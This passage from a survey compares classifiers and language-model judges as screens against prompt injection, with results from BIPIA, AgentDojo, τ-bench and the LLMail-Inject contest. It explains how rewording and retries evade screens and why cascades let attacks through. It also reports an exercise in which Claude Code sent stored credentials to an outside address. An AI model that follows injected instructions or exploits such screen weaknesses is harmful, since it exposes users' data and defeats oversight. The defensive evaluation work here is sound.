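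A likely reason is that the classifier gives one score to the whole text, so several ordinary sentences outweigh a single odd one. Splitting long emails into 512-token segments would not help much, because 600 characters of English is only about 150 tokens. Scoring each sentence separately, as the context-aware classifier of Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik does, addresses the problem more directly but creates many more chances for a false alarm. The texts in Biswas's main tests had a median length of 19 tokens, so Protect AI's classifier might miss injections buried in full-length emails more often than it missed those in his tests.

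### Automated rewording of 91 injections

If a classifier reacts to particular content and phrasing, rewording an attack should lower the attack's score. Biswas took 91 injections, 13 from each of seven BIPIA categories, and had a language model rewrite them as ordinary document text while keeping the instruction. He used each classifier's scores to choose among the versions, as a simple adaptive attacker would. He then tried the chosen versions on the guarded model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

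| | Prompt Guard 2 | Protect AI's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, original wording | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Miss rate, reworded | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Attack success, original wording | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Attack success, reworded | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Reworded attacks that passed the classifier and succeeded | 15.4% | 16.5% |

After rewording, Prompt Guard 2 caught only one of the 91 injections, but fewer of them worked on the guarded model. With no screen in place, 35 injections succeeded in their original wording, compared with 14 of the 91 in the versions chosen to evade Prompt Guard 2.

 

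Biswas reports that an automated rewriter can turn about one injection in six into a working attack that the classifier passes. That is correct, but many of those injections would have passed and worked without rewriting. When he earlier tested all 210 original injections on the same guarded model, 23% got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 29% did so with Protect AI's classifier. Rewording every injection therefore seems to have given the attacker fewer successes than sending the originals. The drop may partly be chance, because the two tests used different numbers of injections and their error ranges overlap, but there is no sign of a gain. Biswas regards his figures as a lower bound because he used one rewriter with few attempts. A more persistent attacker would probably lose fewer successes by rewording.

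Evading the classifier made the attacks somewhat less effective because the classifier and the guarded model react to some of the same features. A blunt command is easy for a classifier to recognise, and it also leads a model to treat the sentence as an order. Biswas had asked the guarded model to summarise each document, and a model can easily summarise an instruction that reads like ordinary document text instead of following it.

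Paraphrasing can also weaken injections when the application does it as a defence. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested injections written to blend in with the surrounding subject matter. When the application paraphrased untrusted text before the guarded model read it, attack success fell from 14.4% to 4.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 22.2% to 10.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.1% to 3.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The application's paraphrase isn't designed to preserve the attack, so the drop in attack success is larger than an attacker would accept. The results still show that much of an injection's effectiveness can depend on its exact wording.

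Protection in Biswas's test varied by type of injection. Emoji requests had worked every time in their original form. After rewording, 9 of 13 still passed Protect AI's classifier and worked, as did 4 of 13 with Prompt Guard 2. Reversed text, ciphers and misinformation never succeeded, but they had rarely worked to begin with. Each category had only 13 injections, so these figures are a rough guide.

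A judge that compares a document with the user's request may plausibly cope better with polite phrasing, because an unrelated request stays unrelated however mildly someone words it. Biswas's results neither support nor contradict this, because he did not run the rewording test, or the experiments on placement and filler, on his judge. In the related task of content moderation, a capable judge was still sensitive to wording. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when they added one sentence asking only why someone might make a harmful request, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, against 9% for Jev. They note that letting such a message through is not necessarily a mistake.

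### Trigger words in harmless text

A screen that relies on wording should also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text that contains the wrong words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* why training encourages this. Suppose a word occurs in 900 of 1,000 training attacks and in 10 of 1,000 harmless texts. A rule that checks only for that word labels 1,890 of the 2,000 texts (94.5%) correctly. Because training rewards correct labels, a model can get most of the reward from this shortcut without learning anything about intent. Training would penalise the shortcut only on harmless examples that resemble attacks.

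To measure the effect, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, each containing three words typical of attacks. They compared the share of these prompts that was flagged with the share flagged in a separate collection of nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts. For the classifiers, they also deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts and scored them again. They gave both collections to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small general models prompted to label each text as a prompt injection or not.

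| Screen | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts flagged, trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Judge: Llama-3-8B | 2.15% | 7.08% | – |
| Judge: Mistral-7B | 0.89% | 2.65% | – |

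The last column is the most informative because it compares each prompt with and without its trigger words. Deletion is a slightly crude control, since it can leave a sentence ungrammatical, but the first two columns compare different prompts, which may also differ in subject and style. Lakera Guard flagged 49 percentage points more of the NotInject prompts than of the ordinary ones, yet deleting the trigger words removed only about 11 of those points, so something else about the prompts must have caused most of its false alarms. Protect AI's classifier depended much more on the words themselves, and its rate fell by 30 points when they were deleted. Prompt Guard 2 flagged few of the prompts even with the words, and nearly all of its false alarms disappeared without them. FMOPS and deepset, two older open classifiers, flagged most harmless text with or without the words and would be of little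 use as screens at these settings.

Both prompted models raised fewer false alarms than any of the classifiers, although their rates also roughly tripled on the NotInject prompts. The counts are small (7.08% of 113 is eight prompts and 2.65% is three), and without a deletion test for these models, it is unclear whether the words caused the increase. The collections also contain no attacks, so a judge could do well on them by almost never answering "yes", without understanding the text. Some judges do worse on such prompts; Gemma raised many false alarms in Wu and Maslowski's test.

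Li and colleagues also tested versions of the two general models that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, using methods called StruQ and SecAlign. The Llama versions flagged 12.39% and 15.93% of the harmless prompts with trigger words, compared with 7.08% for the original model. With Mistral, the StruQ version flagged 15.04% and the SecAlign version flagged none. In three of the four cases, training on attack data made a general model more likely to flag these prompts. Fine-tuning a judge to improve detection may make it flag harmless text with trigger words, as narrow classifiers do, so developers should test for this before using it.

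## Which kind catches more, and why the studies disagree

Neither kind of screen does better in every comparison. On messages to public chatbots, large judge models caught far more attacks than classifiers did, but on the outputs of an agent's tools, small judges did worse than the best new classifiers. Some classifiers also rank first on one test and near the bottom on another. The studies differ in the size of the judge, the form of the texts, the classifiers' training data, the wording of the judge's prompt and the choice of threshold, and any of these can change the ranking.

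### Large judges and chatbot messages

Le and colleagues used 929 messages to test the judge that Singapore's government technology agency runs. The 770 harmless ones came from real users of public-service chatbots and include blunt commands that resemble attacks. An automated process built on GPT-4o wrote the 159 attacks and refined them against the chatbots. Le and colleagues gave the same judge prompt to several general models and kept every screen at a threshold of 0.5. They report precision and detection rates, which are enough to work out the counts in the table.

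| Screen | F1 | Attacks caught, of 159 | Harmless messages flagged, of 770 | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 0.871 | 125 | 3 | 4.04 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 0.863 | 132 | 15 | 2.67 |
| Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | 0.854 | 146 | 37 | 2.02 |
| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.844 | 138 | 30 | 1.52 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.804 | 117 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.355 | 63 | 133 | 0.04 |
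| Prompt Guard | 0.226 | 25 | 37 | 0.04 |

Prompt Guard and the Gemini 3 Flash judge each raised 37 false alarms, but the judge caught 146 attacks and Prompt Guard caught 25. Because their false alarms were equal, a badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap. The four judges have nearly the same F1, but GPT-5.1 flagged 3 harmless messages and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 37. An agency that answers thousands of citizens a day would care more about that difference than about F1.

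The test suits the judge. Many of the attacks are jailbreaks that present a harmful request as fiction, research or an emergency, and many of these fall outside Prompt Guard 2's definition of an attack. The judge's prompt covers them, and it also exempts blunt workflow commands like those in the harmless messages. The same team wrote the prompt and assembled the messages. The result is good evidence that a judge with suitable criteria beats a classifier with unsuitable ones, but weaker evidence about how the two compare on instructions hidden in tool outputs, which the test did not include.

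Le and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.120 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a hosted filter. Their figures imply that it caught 59 attacks and flagged 767 of the 770 harmless messages. A filter that blocked nearly every harmless message would be useless to customers, so the evaluation may have swapped the filter's two verdicts. The real counts would then be 100 attacks caught and 3 false alarms, which is plausible. Either way, the published figure is poor evidence about the product.

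### Small judges and tool outputs

Liu tested fifteen detectors, nearly all of them narrow classifiers, and two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for ten of these screens. The last two columns show the share of harmless tasks each screen would block at its default threshold of 0.5.

| Screen | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, τ-bench |
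|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
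| Protect AI's classifier | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | 9.0% |
| Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | 9.6% |

Liu's main AgentDojo test has 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones. With about six false alarms allowed, the Horizon-Labs classifier caught about 355 of the injections, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model about 300, the Qwen judge about 248 and PIGuard about 9. When Liu repeated the test with five other AgentDojo attack styles, Horizon-Labs caught 87.9%, Prompt Guard 2 78.8% and the judges 64.4% and 61.9%, so this ranking did not depend on the first set of attacks.

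The judges' results are unlikely to come from memorised test material, because Llama-3.1-8B's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release. The judges caught fewer attacks than Horizon-Labs' classifier, even though they were given the user's request and the classifier was not. This is evidence against the idea that context alone makes a judge better, though AgentDojo is a weak test of it.

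Liu's ranking applies only to small judges. On AgentDojo, the GPT-4.1 judge in PromptArmor missed far fewer attacks than Horizon-Labs' classifier did in Liu's test, and it raised fewer false alarms. The two teams did not use identical outputs, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. PromptArmor's error rates were also much lower with larger judges, so size is probably the main reason judges look so much stronger in some studies than in Liu's. A large judge can still fail when its false positive rate is limited to 1%, as GPT-4.1 did in OpenAI's own test.

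The strict limit on false positives also matters. At the default threshold, the Llama judge caught 87.0% of the AgentDojo injections and the Qwen judge 77.5%, but they flagged 11.8% and 6.7% of the harmless outputs, respectively. Both judges would look much better to a team that considered only their detection rates at that threshold.

### Harmless tasks that a screen would block

At default thresholds and with no attacker present, Protect AI's classifier would have blocked 67 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and PIGuard 58. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model would have blocked two, and Horizon-Labs' classifier none. The detection rates were measured at different thresholds. Horizon-Labs' classifier flagged no clean outputs at its default, so its threshold was probably lowered to reach the 1% false-positive rate at which it caught 82.2% of the injections. It may catch fewer at the default.

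A classifier that raises few false alarms on prose can raise many on tool outputs, which are mostly records, lists and short confirmations written by programs for other programs. Protect AI's classifier flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. The share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.0%, so the field names caused many of the false alarms but were not the reason it missed the attacks.

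Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether a detector's rank in one test predicts its rank in another. It compares the order of every pair of detectors in the two tests. The result is 1 if every pair keeps its order, 0 if as many pairs switch as keep it, and −1 if every pair switches. For detection on BIPIA and AgentDojo, the correlation was 0.01. Of the 105 pairs among the fifteen detectors, about 53 kept their order and 52 switched, which is what chance would produce. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the correlation was 0.28, and Liu could not rule out chance there either.

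False-positive rates were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. About five pairs in six kept their order. This is useful because a developer can measure false alarms without any attacks, by running the screen over the agent's own harmless outputs and counting the tasks it would have stopped.

### PIGuard's 95% on BIPIA

In Liu's study, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA injections, far more than any other screen, but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Mozilla.ai had recommended PIGuard based on its BIPIA results in an earlier evaluation, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (November 2025), which reported F1 scores for ten open classifiers on BIPIA's emails and tables. PIGuard scored 0.86 on emails and 0.91 on tables, and was the only one to do well on both. Sentinel scored 0.87 on emails but 0.03 on tables, and the second version of Protect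 AI's classifier scored 0.63 and 0.07. Mozilla.ai did not compare these classifiers with judges on injections.

Those F1 scores are inflated because attacks made up half of the email test and two thirds of the table test. A screen that flagged everything would score 0.67 on the emails and 0.80 on the tables. On the Singapore messages, where attacks are rarer, it would score 0.29, still higher than Prompt Guard's 0.226. F1 scores from tests with different proportions of attacks are therefore not comparable.

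Mozilla.ai used the same 11,248 harmless prompts in its email and table tests. PIGuard's precision and detection rates imply that it flagged about a quarter of them. Its precision rose from 0.79 on emails to 0.88 on tables because the table test had twice as many attacks. The harmless prompts came from WildGuardMix, a collection of chat prompts, while every email and table contained an attack, so a screen could have scored perfectly by flagging anything that looked like an email or a table, even if it couldn't recognise an injection.

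Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA document, ignoring capitalization and spacing. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half, 6 of the 50 code attacks, 31% of the clean emails and 22% of the clean code documents. In all, 1,116 of its training examples were complete BIPIA inputs, with or without an attack.

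Liu's 95.1% counts only the attacks from BIPIA's test half, none of which were in PIGuard's training data. With both halves included, the figure is 97.9%. Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is normal practice. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source and are embedded in the same kinds of document, so a good score on the test half does not predict performance on a different agent's tool outputs.

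Liu used another overlap to test whether PIGuard had simply learned BIPIA's attack phrases. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions that he planted in τ-bench's product names, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the nine new instructions. With only nine new instructions, the difference means little, but the familiar attacks should have been much easier to catch if memorised phrases were what mattered. Liu concludes that a classifier works on texts whose form resembles its training examples, whether or not the attack is familiar.

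Horizon-Labs' classifier fits this explanation. Horizon-Labs trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and publishes the script that assembles the training data. Liu searched the five public datasets with such injections and found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no AgentDojo templates, though his search detects only exact copies and would have missed paraphrases. The classifier led both agent benchmarks but caught only 37.7% of the BIPIA attacks.

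In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much results are inflated when a classifier is tested on texts from the same sources it was trained on. He collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. When the training and test texts came from the same datasets, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When he trained without one dataset and tested on it, for each dataset in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On one dataset, accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1%.

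The likely reason is that many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts. A classifier can learn to recognise emails from the Enron archive, for example, and label them all harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, so the texts do contain clues that make this shortcut possible. Removing the most obvious clues did not close the gap, and Fomin does not claim to have proved that these clues cause the gap.

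### Four wordings of one judge's prompt

A judge needs no training examples, but its results depend on its prompt. Fomin ran Llama-3.1-8B as a judge on 10,054 texts from three collections of indirect injections and three of harmless text, changing only the prompt between runs.

| Prompt | Detection of indirect injections | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
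| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Part of this range reflects a real improvement. Naming the threat doubled detection and reduced false alarms, so the judge became better at separating attacks from harmless text. The security-analyst prompt doubled detection again but multiplied the average false-positive rate by more than five, which could mean only that the judge needed less evidence to call something an attack. The rate was higher still on the harmless BIPIA emails, where the judge flagged 91.1%, so an email assistant behind it would receive very little mail.

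An evaluator who tried only one prompt could therefore have found that either kind catches more, depending on the prompt. In Fomin's wider test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model did far better than the judge with the plain prompt. It caught 37.3% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, while the judge caught 7.1% with a false-positive rate of 4.4%. With three examples in its prompt, the judge caught 46.0% of the smaller sample, more than Prompt Guard 2 caught in the wider test, but it raised more false alarms and the mix of texts was different.

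Fomin also found that the model's activations contained more useful information than its answers. His probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 68.2% of the injections in the smaller sample at a false-positive rate of 3.4%. When he asked the same model for a verdict, it caught 46.0% at almost the same false-positive rate. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled attacks, though none came from the dataset it was tested on. Better prompts might close some of the gap.

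He tried a fifth prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but on attacks the answers always broke off before the verdict. A longer limit on the answer might have fixed this, so the set-up was more at fault than the method. Le and colleagues had better results with written reasoning. Their structured prompt gave a higher F1 than OpenAI's prompt for detecting jailbreaks on every model they tried. Turning on the models' hidden reasoning as well lowered the F1 in every case. Le and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning adds needless complexity when the prompt already sets out the steps.

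Prompt wording may also explain a difference between the other two studies. Liu and Biswas both used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge and tested it on BIPIA injections that change the form of the answer. Liu asked the judge about actions or tasks that the user had not requested, and it caught 1% of these injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Biswas asked only about prompt injection, and his judge caught 19.5% at an even lower false-positive rate. A request to reverse the text is not obviously an action or a new task, so the judge may have been correct not to flag it under Liu's prompt. The two studies also used different selections of documents, so wording is unlikely to be the only cause.

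### A threshold carried over from ordinary prompts

Biswas kept each screen at the threshold he had set on ordinary harmless prompts. Of the attacks that came with those prompts, the Qwen judge missed 31.2%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model 53.2%, Protect AI's classifier 54.8% and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model 83.7%.

The comparison is harder to interpret on BIPIA documents. The table covers the 150 injections that override the assistant's task without adding harmful content. For the last column, Biswas chose new thresholds at which the classifiers flagged 1% of the harmless BIPIA documents.

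| Screen | AUROC | Miss rate, original threshold | Harmless documents flagged, original threshold | Miss rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |

The judge had a higher miss rate than two of the classifiers, but it flagged almost no harmless documents. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 documents, 100 of which contain such an injection. At these rates, the judge would flag about 20 of the attacks and roughly a dozen harmless documents. Prompt Guard 2's larger model would flag about 31 attacks and more than 1,400 harmless documents, and few people would keep reading its warnings. Protect AI's classifier flagged harmless documents more often than attacks, which is why its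 AUROC is below 0.5.

A new threshold can help a screen only if it scores most attacks above most harmless texts. Suppose a threshold of 0.10 was set using ordinary prompts, and a judge scores every harmless email below 0.01 and every attack between 0.01 and 0.05. All the attacks pass, although a threshold of 0.01 would catch them all without a false alarm. If a classifier instead gives attacks and harmless emails the same spread of scores, any threshold low enough to catch half the attacks also flags half the harmless emails, and moving it only trades missed attacks for false alarms or the reverse.

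The judge in Biswas's test resembles the invented judge. Its scores separate attacks from harmless documents fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909, and its original threshold was stricter than necessary on these documents. The classifiers are closer to the invented classifier, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63. Their new thresholds removed most of the false alarms but also nearly all of the correct detections. Biswas concludes that the judge needs a better threshold and the classifiers need different training.

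It is less certain how much the judge would gain. At its original threshold it caught 19.5% of the attacks and flagged 0.1% of the harmless documents. An AUROC of 0.909 is consistent with detection anywhere from about 20% to about 90% at 1% false positives, depending on where the overlapping scores lie. In the worst case, a few harmless documents outscore most of the attacks. Detection could then stay at 19.5% until the false-positive rate reached

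0.091 / 0.805 = 0.113

or about 11%. Here 0.091 is the area missing from a perfect AUROC and 0.805 is the share of attacks still missed. Liu's results are a reason for caution. He set the Qwen judge's threshold on BIPIA's own harmless texts, and it still caught only 14.9% of the BIPIA attacks at 1% false positives, with an AUROC of 0.81.

The original threshold was too strict for emails and tables but too lenient elsewhere. In a collection of jailbreaks and harmless chat prompts, the judge flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts, and Prompt Guard 2's larger model flagged 16.6%. The best threshold for Fomin's probes also varied by dataset, from 0.01 to 0.73. A team that screens chat messages, emails and database records may therefore need a separate threshold for each, whichever kind of screen it uses.

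### One judge and one classifier in six tests

Liu and Biswas seem to disagree about which kind of screen is better, but both tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. The next table compares their results. Detection rates are at 1% false positives, except for the judge in the last two rows. There, the judge flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, and it would catch at least as many attacks at 1%.

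| Test | Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt Guard 2 86M |
|---|---|---|
| Liu: AgentDojo | 57.4% | 69.4% |
| Liu: τ-bench | 54.3% | 57.9% |
| Liu: BIPIA, all types of attack | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| Biswas: direct prompts | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Biswas: BIPIA, harmful content | 53.3% | 31.7% |
| Biswas: BIPIA, task overrides | 19.5% | 4.0% |

The two studies mostly agree where their tests overlap. On BIPIA, the judge did better in both, though by less in Liu's. Prompt Guard 2 was clearly ahead only on AgentDojo, where the attacks are explicit commands to the model, some of them telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to detect such commands. Its lead was less than four points on τ-bench, where the attacks are instructions added to product names, and it trailed the judge on BIPIA, where most of the attacks are plain requests. Biswas's direct prompts also fit this pattern,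 because Fomin describes that collection as a mixture of political bias and attempts to override instructions, so many of its attacks lie outside Meta's definition too.

Both kinds of screen mostly did badly on BIPIA's requests for an unrelated but harmless task. In Liu's study, PIGuard caught 93% of them and the first Prompt Guard 39%, while no other screen he compared caught more than 20%. Biswas left these requests out of his tests, which affects the overall detection rate a good deal. Whether a screen should flag them depends on what the assistant can do. A stray request for a book recommendation is only a nuisance if the assistant just writes summaries, but an agent that carries out any unrelated request in an email may later carry out a harmful one.

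## Whether either screen can stand alone, and what running both achieves

Both kinds of screen have caught nearly every attack in some tests and far fewer in others, and in most of those tests the attacker could not react to the screen. Some people conclude that no application should depend on either kind. Others reply that an unreliable filter can still be worth running. A developer who wants more protection can run both, but the benefit depends on how the two are connected and whether they miss the same attacks.

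### The argument against relying on any screen

In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison rejected countering prompt injection with a second AI system, such as a classifier that reads the user's text first. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he wrote that he was deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", because in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". A detection rate gives every attack in a test set equal weight, but a real attacker needs only one that works and can then use it against every user of the same application.

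Attackers can also try again. Suppose that each new version of an attack has a 5% chance of passing the screen, independently of earlier versions. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

1 − 0.95^n

which exceeds one half at 14 versions and 95% at 59.

Real attempts are not independent, but retrying still helps attackers a great deal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in an agent benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 9.5%, so some targets were probably much harder than others. These figures measure how well the guarded model resists attacks, but the same reasoning applies to a screen.

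Anthropic concludes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and that defences based on models, including classifiers, are not enough on their own. Its engineers first limit what the agent can reach. They run the agent's code in a sandbox, restrict its network access and keep passwords outside the sandbox, so that the agent cannot send them to an attacker, whatever it reads.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A judge that compares actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch, because the request itself contained the instruction. Anthropic says only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

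Liu, who treats his own detection rates as upper bounds, recommends combining a detector with designs that keep untrusted data away from the part of the system that plans the agent's actions. These designs work without having to recognise an injection. He cites Nasr and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that defences evaluated on fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones.

### The case for a filter that sometimes fails

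Hard limits can fail too. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could send data only to approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service. A malicious file led the agent to upload the user's files to an account on that service that the attacker controlled. Anthropic has since closed this route, but the general problem remains. An email assistant, for example, has to send emails, and no network rule can reliably tell a useful email from a harmful one.

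Anthropic also uses screens, but objects to relying on a screen alone. In an article on defending its browser agent, Anthropic describes a 1% attack success rate as a "meaningful risk" and says it scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context. In its engineering account, it recommends checking tool outputs before the agent reads them, because after a successful injection the log shows only an authorised call. It adds that a small, fast model can do the checking.

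The best evidence on how well screens work against attackers who can retry comes from a public contest. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message its user had not requested. The organisers told them which defences were in place and, after each attempt, whether the email had passed.

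The defences included one of Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifiers, a judge model and TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a language model's internal activations after it reads the email. The organisers also tested spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in it. Some levels used one defence, and others used all of them together.

In the first phase, participants made about 371,000 submissions, and fewer than 1% succeeded completely. Of the emails that led the assistant to send exactly the message the attacker wanted, the detectors flagged about 21,400 and missed about 3,000. They therefore stopped about 88% of the submissions that would otherwise have succeeded.

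Evasion also seems to have weakened the attacks. The assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of flagged emails and 4% of unflagged ones. The real difference may be smaller, because participants also used submissions to explore the defences, and some unflagged emails were probably harmless. Still, the result agrees with Biswas's rewording test, in which attacks that evaded the classifier often stopped working.

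Biswas found no such difference for attacks that nobody had adapted to the screen. The injections that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed worked about as often as those it caught, so he calls its protection incidental. Even so, it stopped 40% of the working attacks on one guarded model and 47% on the other. Stopping an attack by accident still protects the user, but the same threshold also raised many false alarms.

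The next table gives the contest results. Success rates are for the most complex level, where the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini and the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. The two columns on attacks caught come from a later replay of every submission that had made the assistant call its email tool. The last column shows false positives on 1,000 emails from the Enron archive.

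| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average tries before first success | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| Judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| All defences | 16.6% | – | 99.8% | – | 10.0% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks in the first phase, but almost a third of the teams that attacked it at this level eventually got through. The two figures differ partly because the replay included many attacks written for other defences, and partly because teams kept trying, as Willison's objection would predict.

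Teams that got past the judge also needed far more tries, 506 on average compared with 89 for the classifier. These averages cover all four levels and include only teams that succeeded. The number of tries varied so widely that a few very persistent teams must have raised the averages. An attacker without the contest's feedback would probably need more tries, and hundreds of odd emails to one company might attract attention. But anyone can download Prompt Guard and practise on it privately, so a public classifier loses some of this protection.

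The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier. It flagged none of the Enron emails, whereas the judge flagged 5%, so the classifier could have used a lower threshold and caught more attacks. With all the detectors running, 10% of the Enron emails triggered an alarm. If the errors are independent, an assistant that reads twenty such emails per task would trigger at least one false alarm in 88% of its tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues say this rate would be too high for deployment without further adjustment.

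In the second phase, nobody got past the full set of defences when GPT-4o mini ran the assistant. The organisers had updated the classifier and TaskTracker, revised the judge's prompt, added a blocklist and changed the assistant's instructions, so they cannot attribute the improvement to any one of these.

### Two ways to connect a classifier and a judge

In a parallel arrangement, both screens read every text and the application acts if either flags it. In a cascade, the classifier reads every text, passes those with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the judge only those it is unsure about. A cascade is attractive because the slow and expensive judge reads only a small share of the traffic.

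The weakness of a cascade is that the attacks a classifier misses seldom receive uncertain scores. Suppose the judge reads only texts that score between 0.1 and 0.9. In Biswas's test, the task-overriding injections that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed had an average score of about 0.002, and those that Protect AI's classifier missed averaged about 0.007. All of these attacks scored below 0.1, so the cascade would have passed every one without sending it to the judge. Biswas makes the same objection to any scheme that refers only low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger check.

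A developer could widen the range so that the judge reads everything Prompt Guard 2 scores at 0.004 or above. The judge would then receive 30.7% of these attacks and 14.5% of the harmless documents, but the other 69.3% of the attacks would still pass. With an AUROC of 0.625, a harmless document scores higher than an attack in 37.5% of random pairs. A limit low enough to include most of the attacks would therefore send the judge a large share of the traffic, and the cascade would save little.

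Reversing the order would not help, because the attacks that Biswas's judge missed scored even closer to zero. But a cascade can reduce false alarms. If the judge rechecks everything that Prompt Guard 2 flags and makes the final decision, the share of harmless documents flagged falls from 14.5% to at most 0.1%. However, the pair cannot catch more than the 19.5% of attacks that the judge would catch alone.

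Averaging the two scores has a similar problem. If the classifier gives an attack 0.001 and the judge gives it 0.8, the average is about 0.40, and the attack passes at a threshold of 0.5 even though the judge's score alone would have blocked it. Le and colleagues tested weighted averages of several judges, choosing the weights on part of their data and measuring F1 on the rest. GPT-5.1 scored 0.880 alone and 0.896 with GPT-5 mini. Four of the ten pairs, including this one, did better than their better member, and six did worse. All five combinations of four judges did worse than the best three of their members. These were all general models with the same prompt, so the test does not show how a judge and a classifier would do together.

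### How many attacks get past both

Biswas found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 69.3% of task-overriding injections and the judge missed 80.5%. At those rates, the classifier would catch 307 of 1,000 such attacks and the judge 195. Running both in parallel would catch between 307 and 502, depending on how many attacks both catch.

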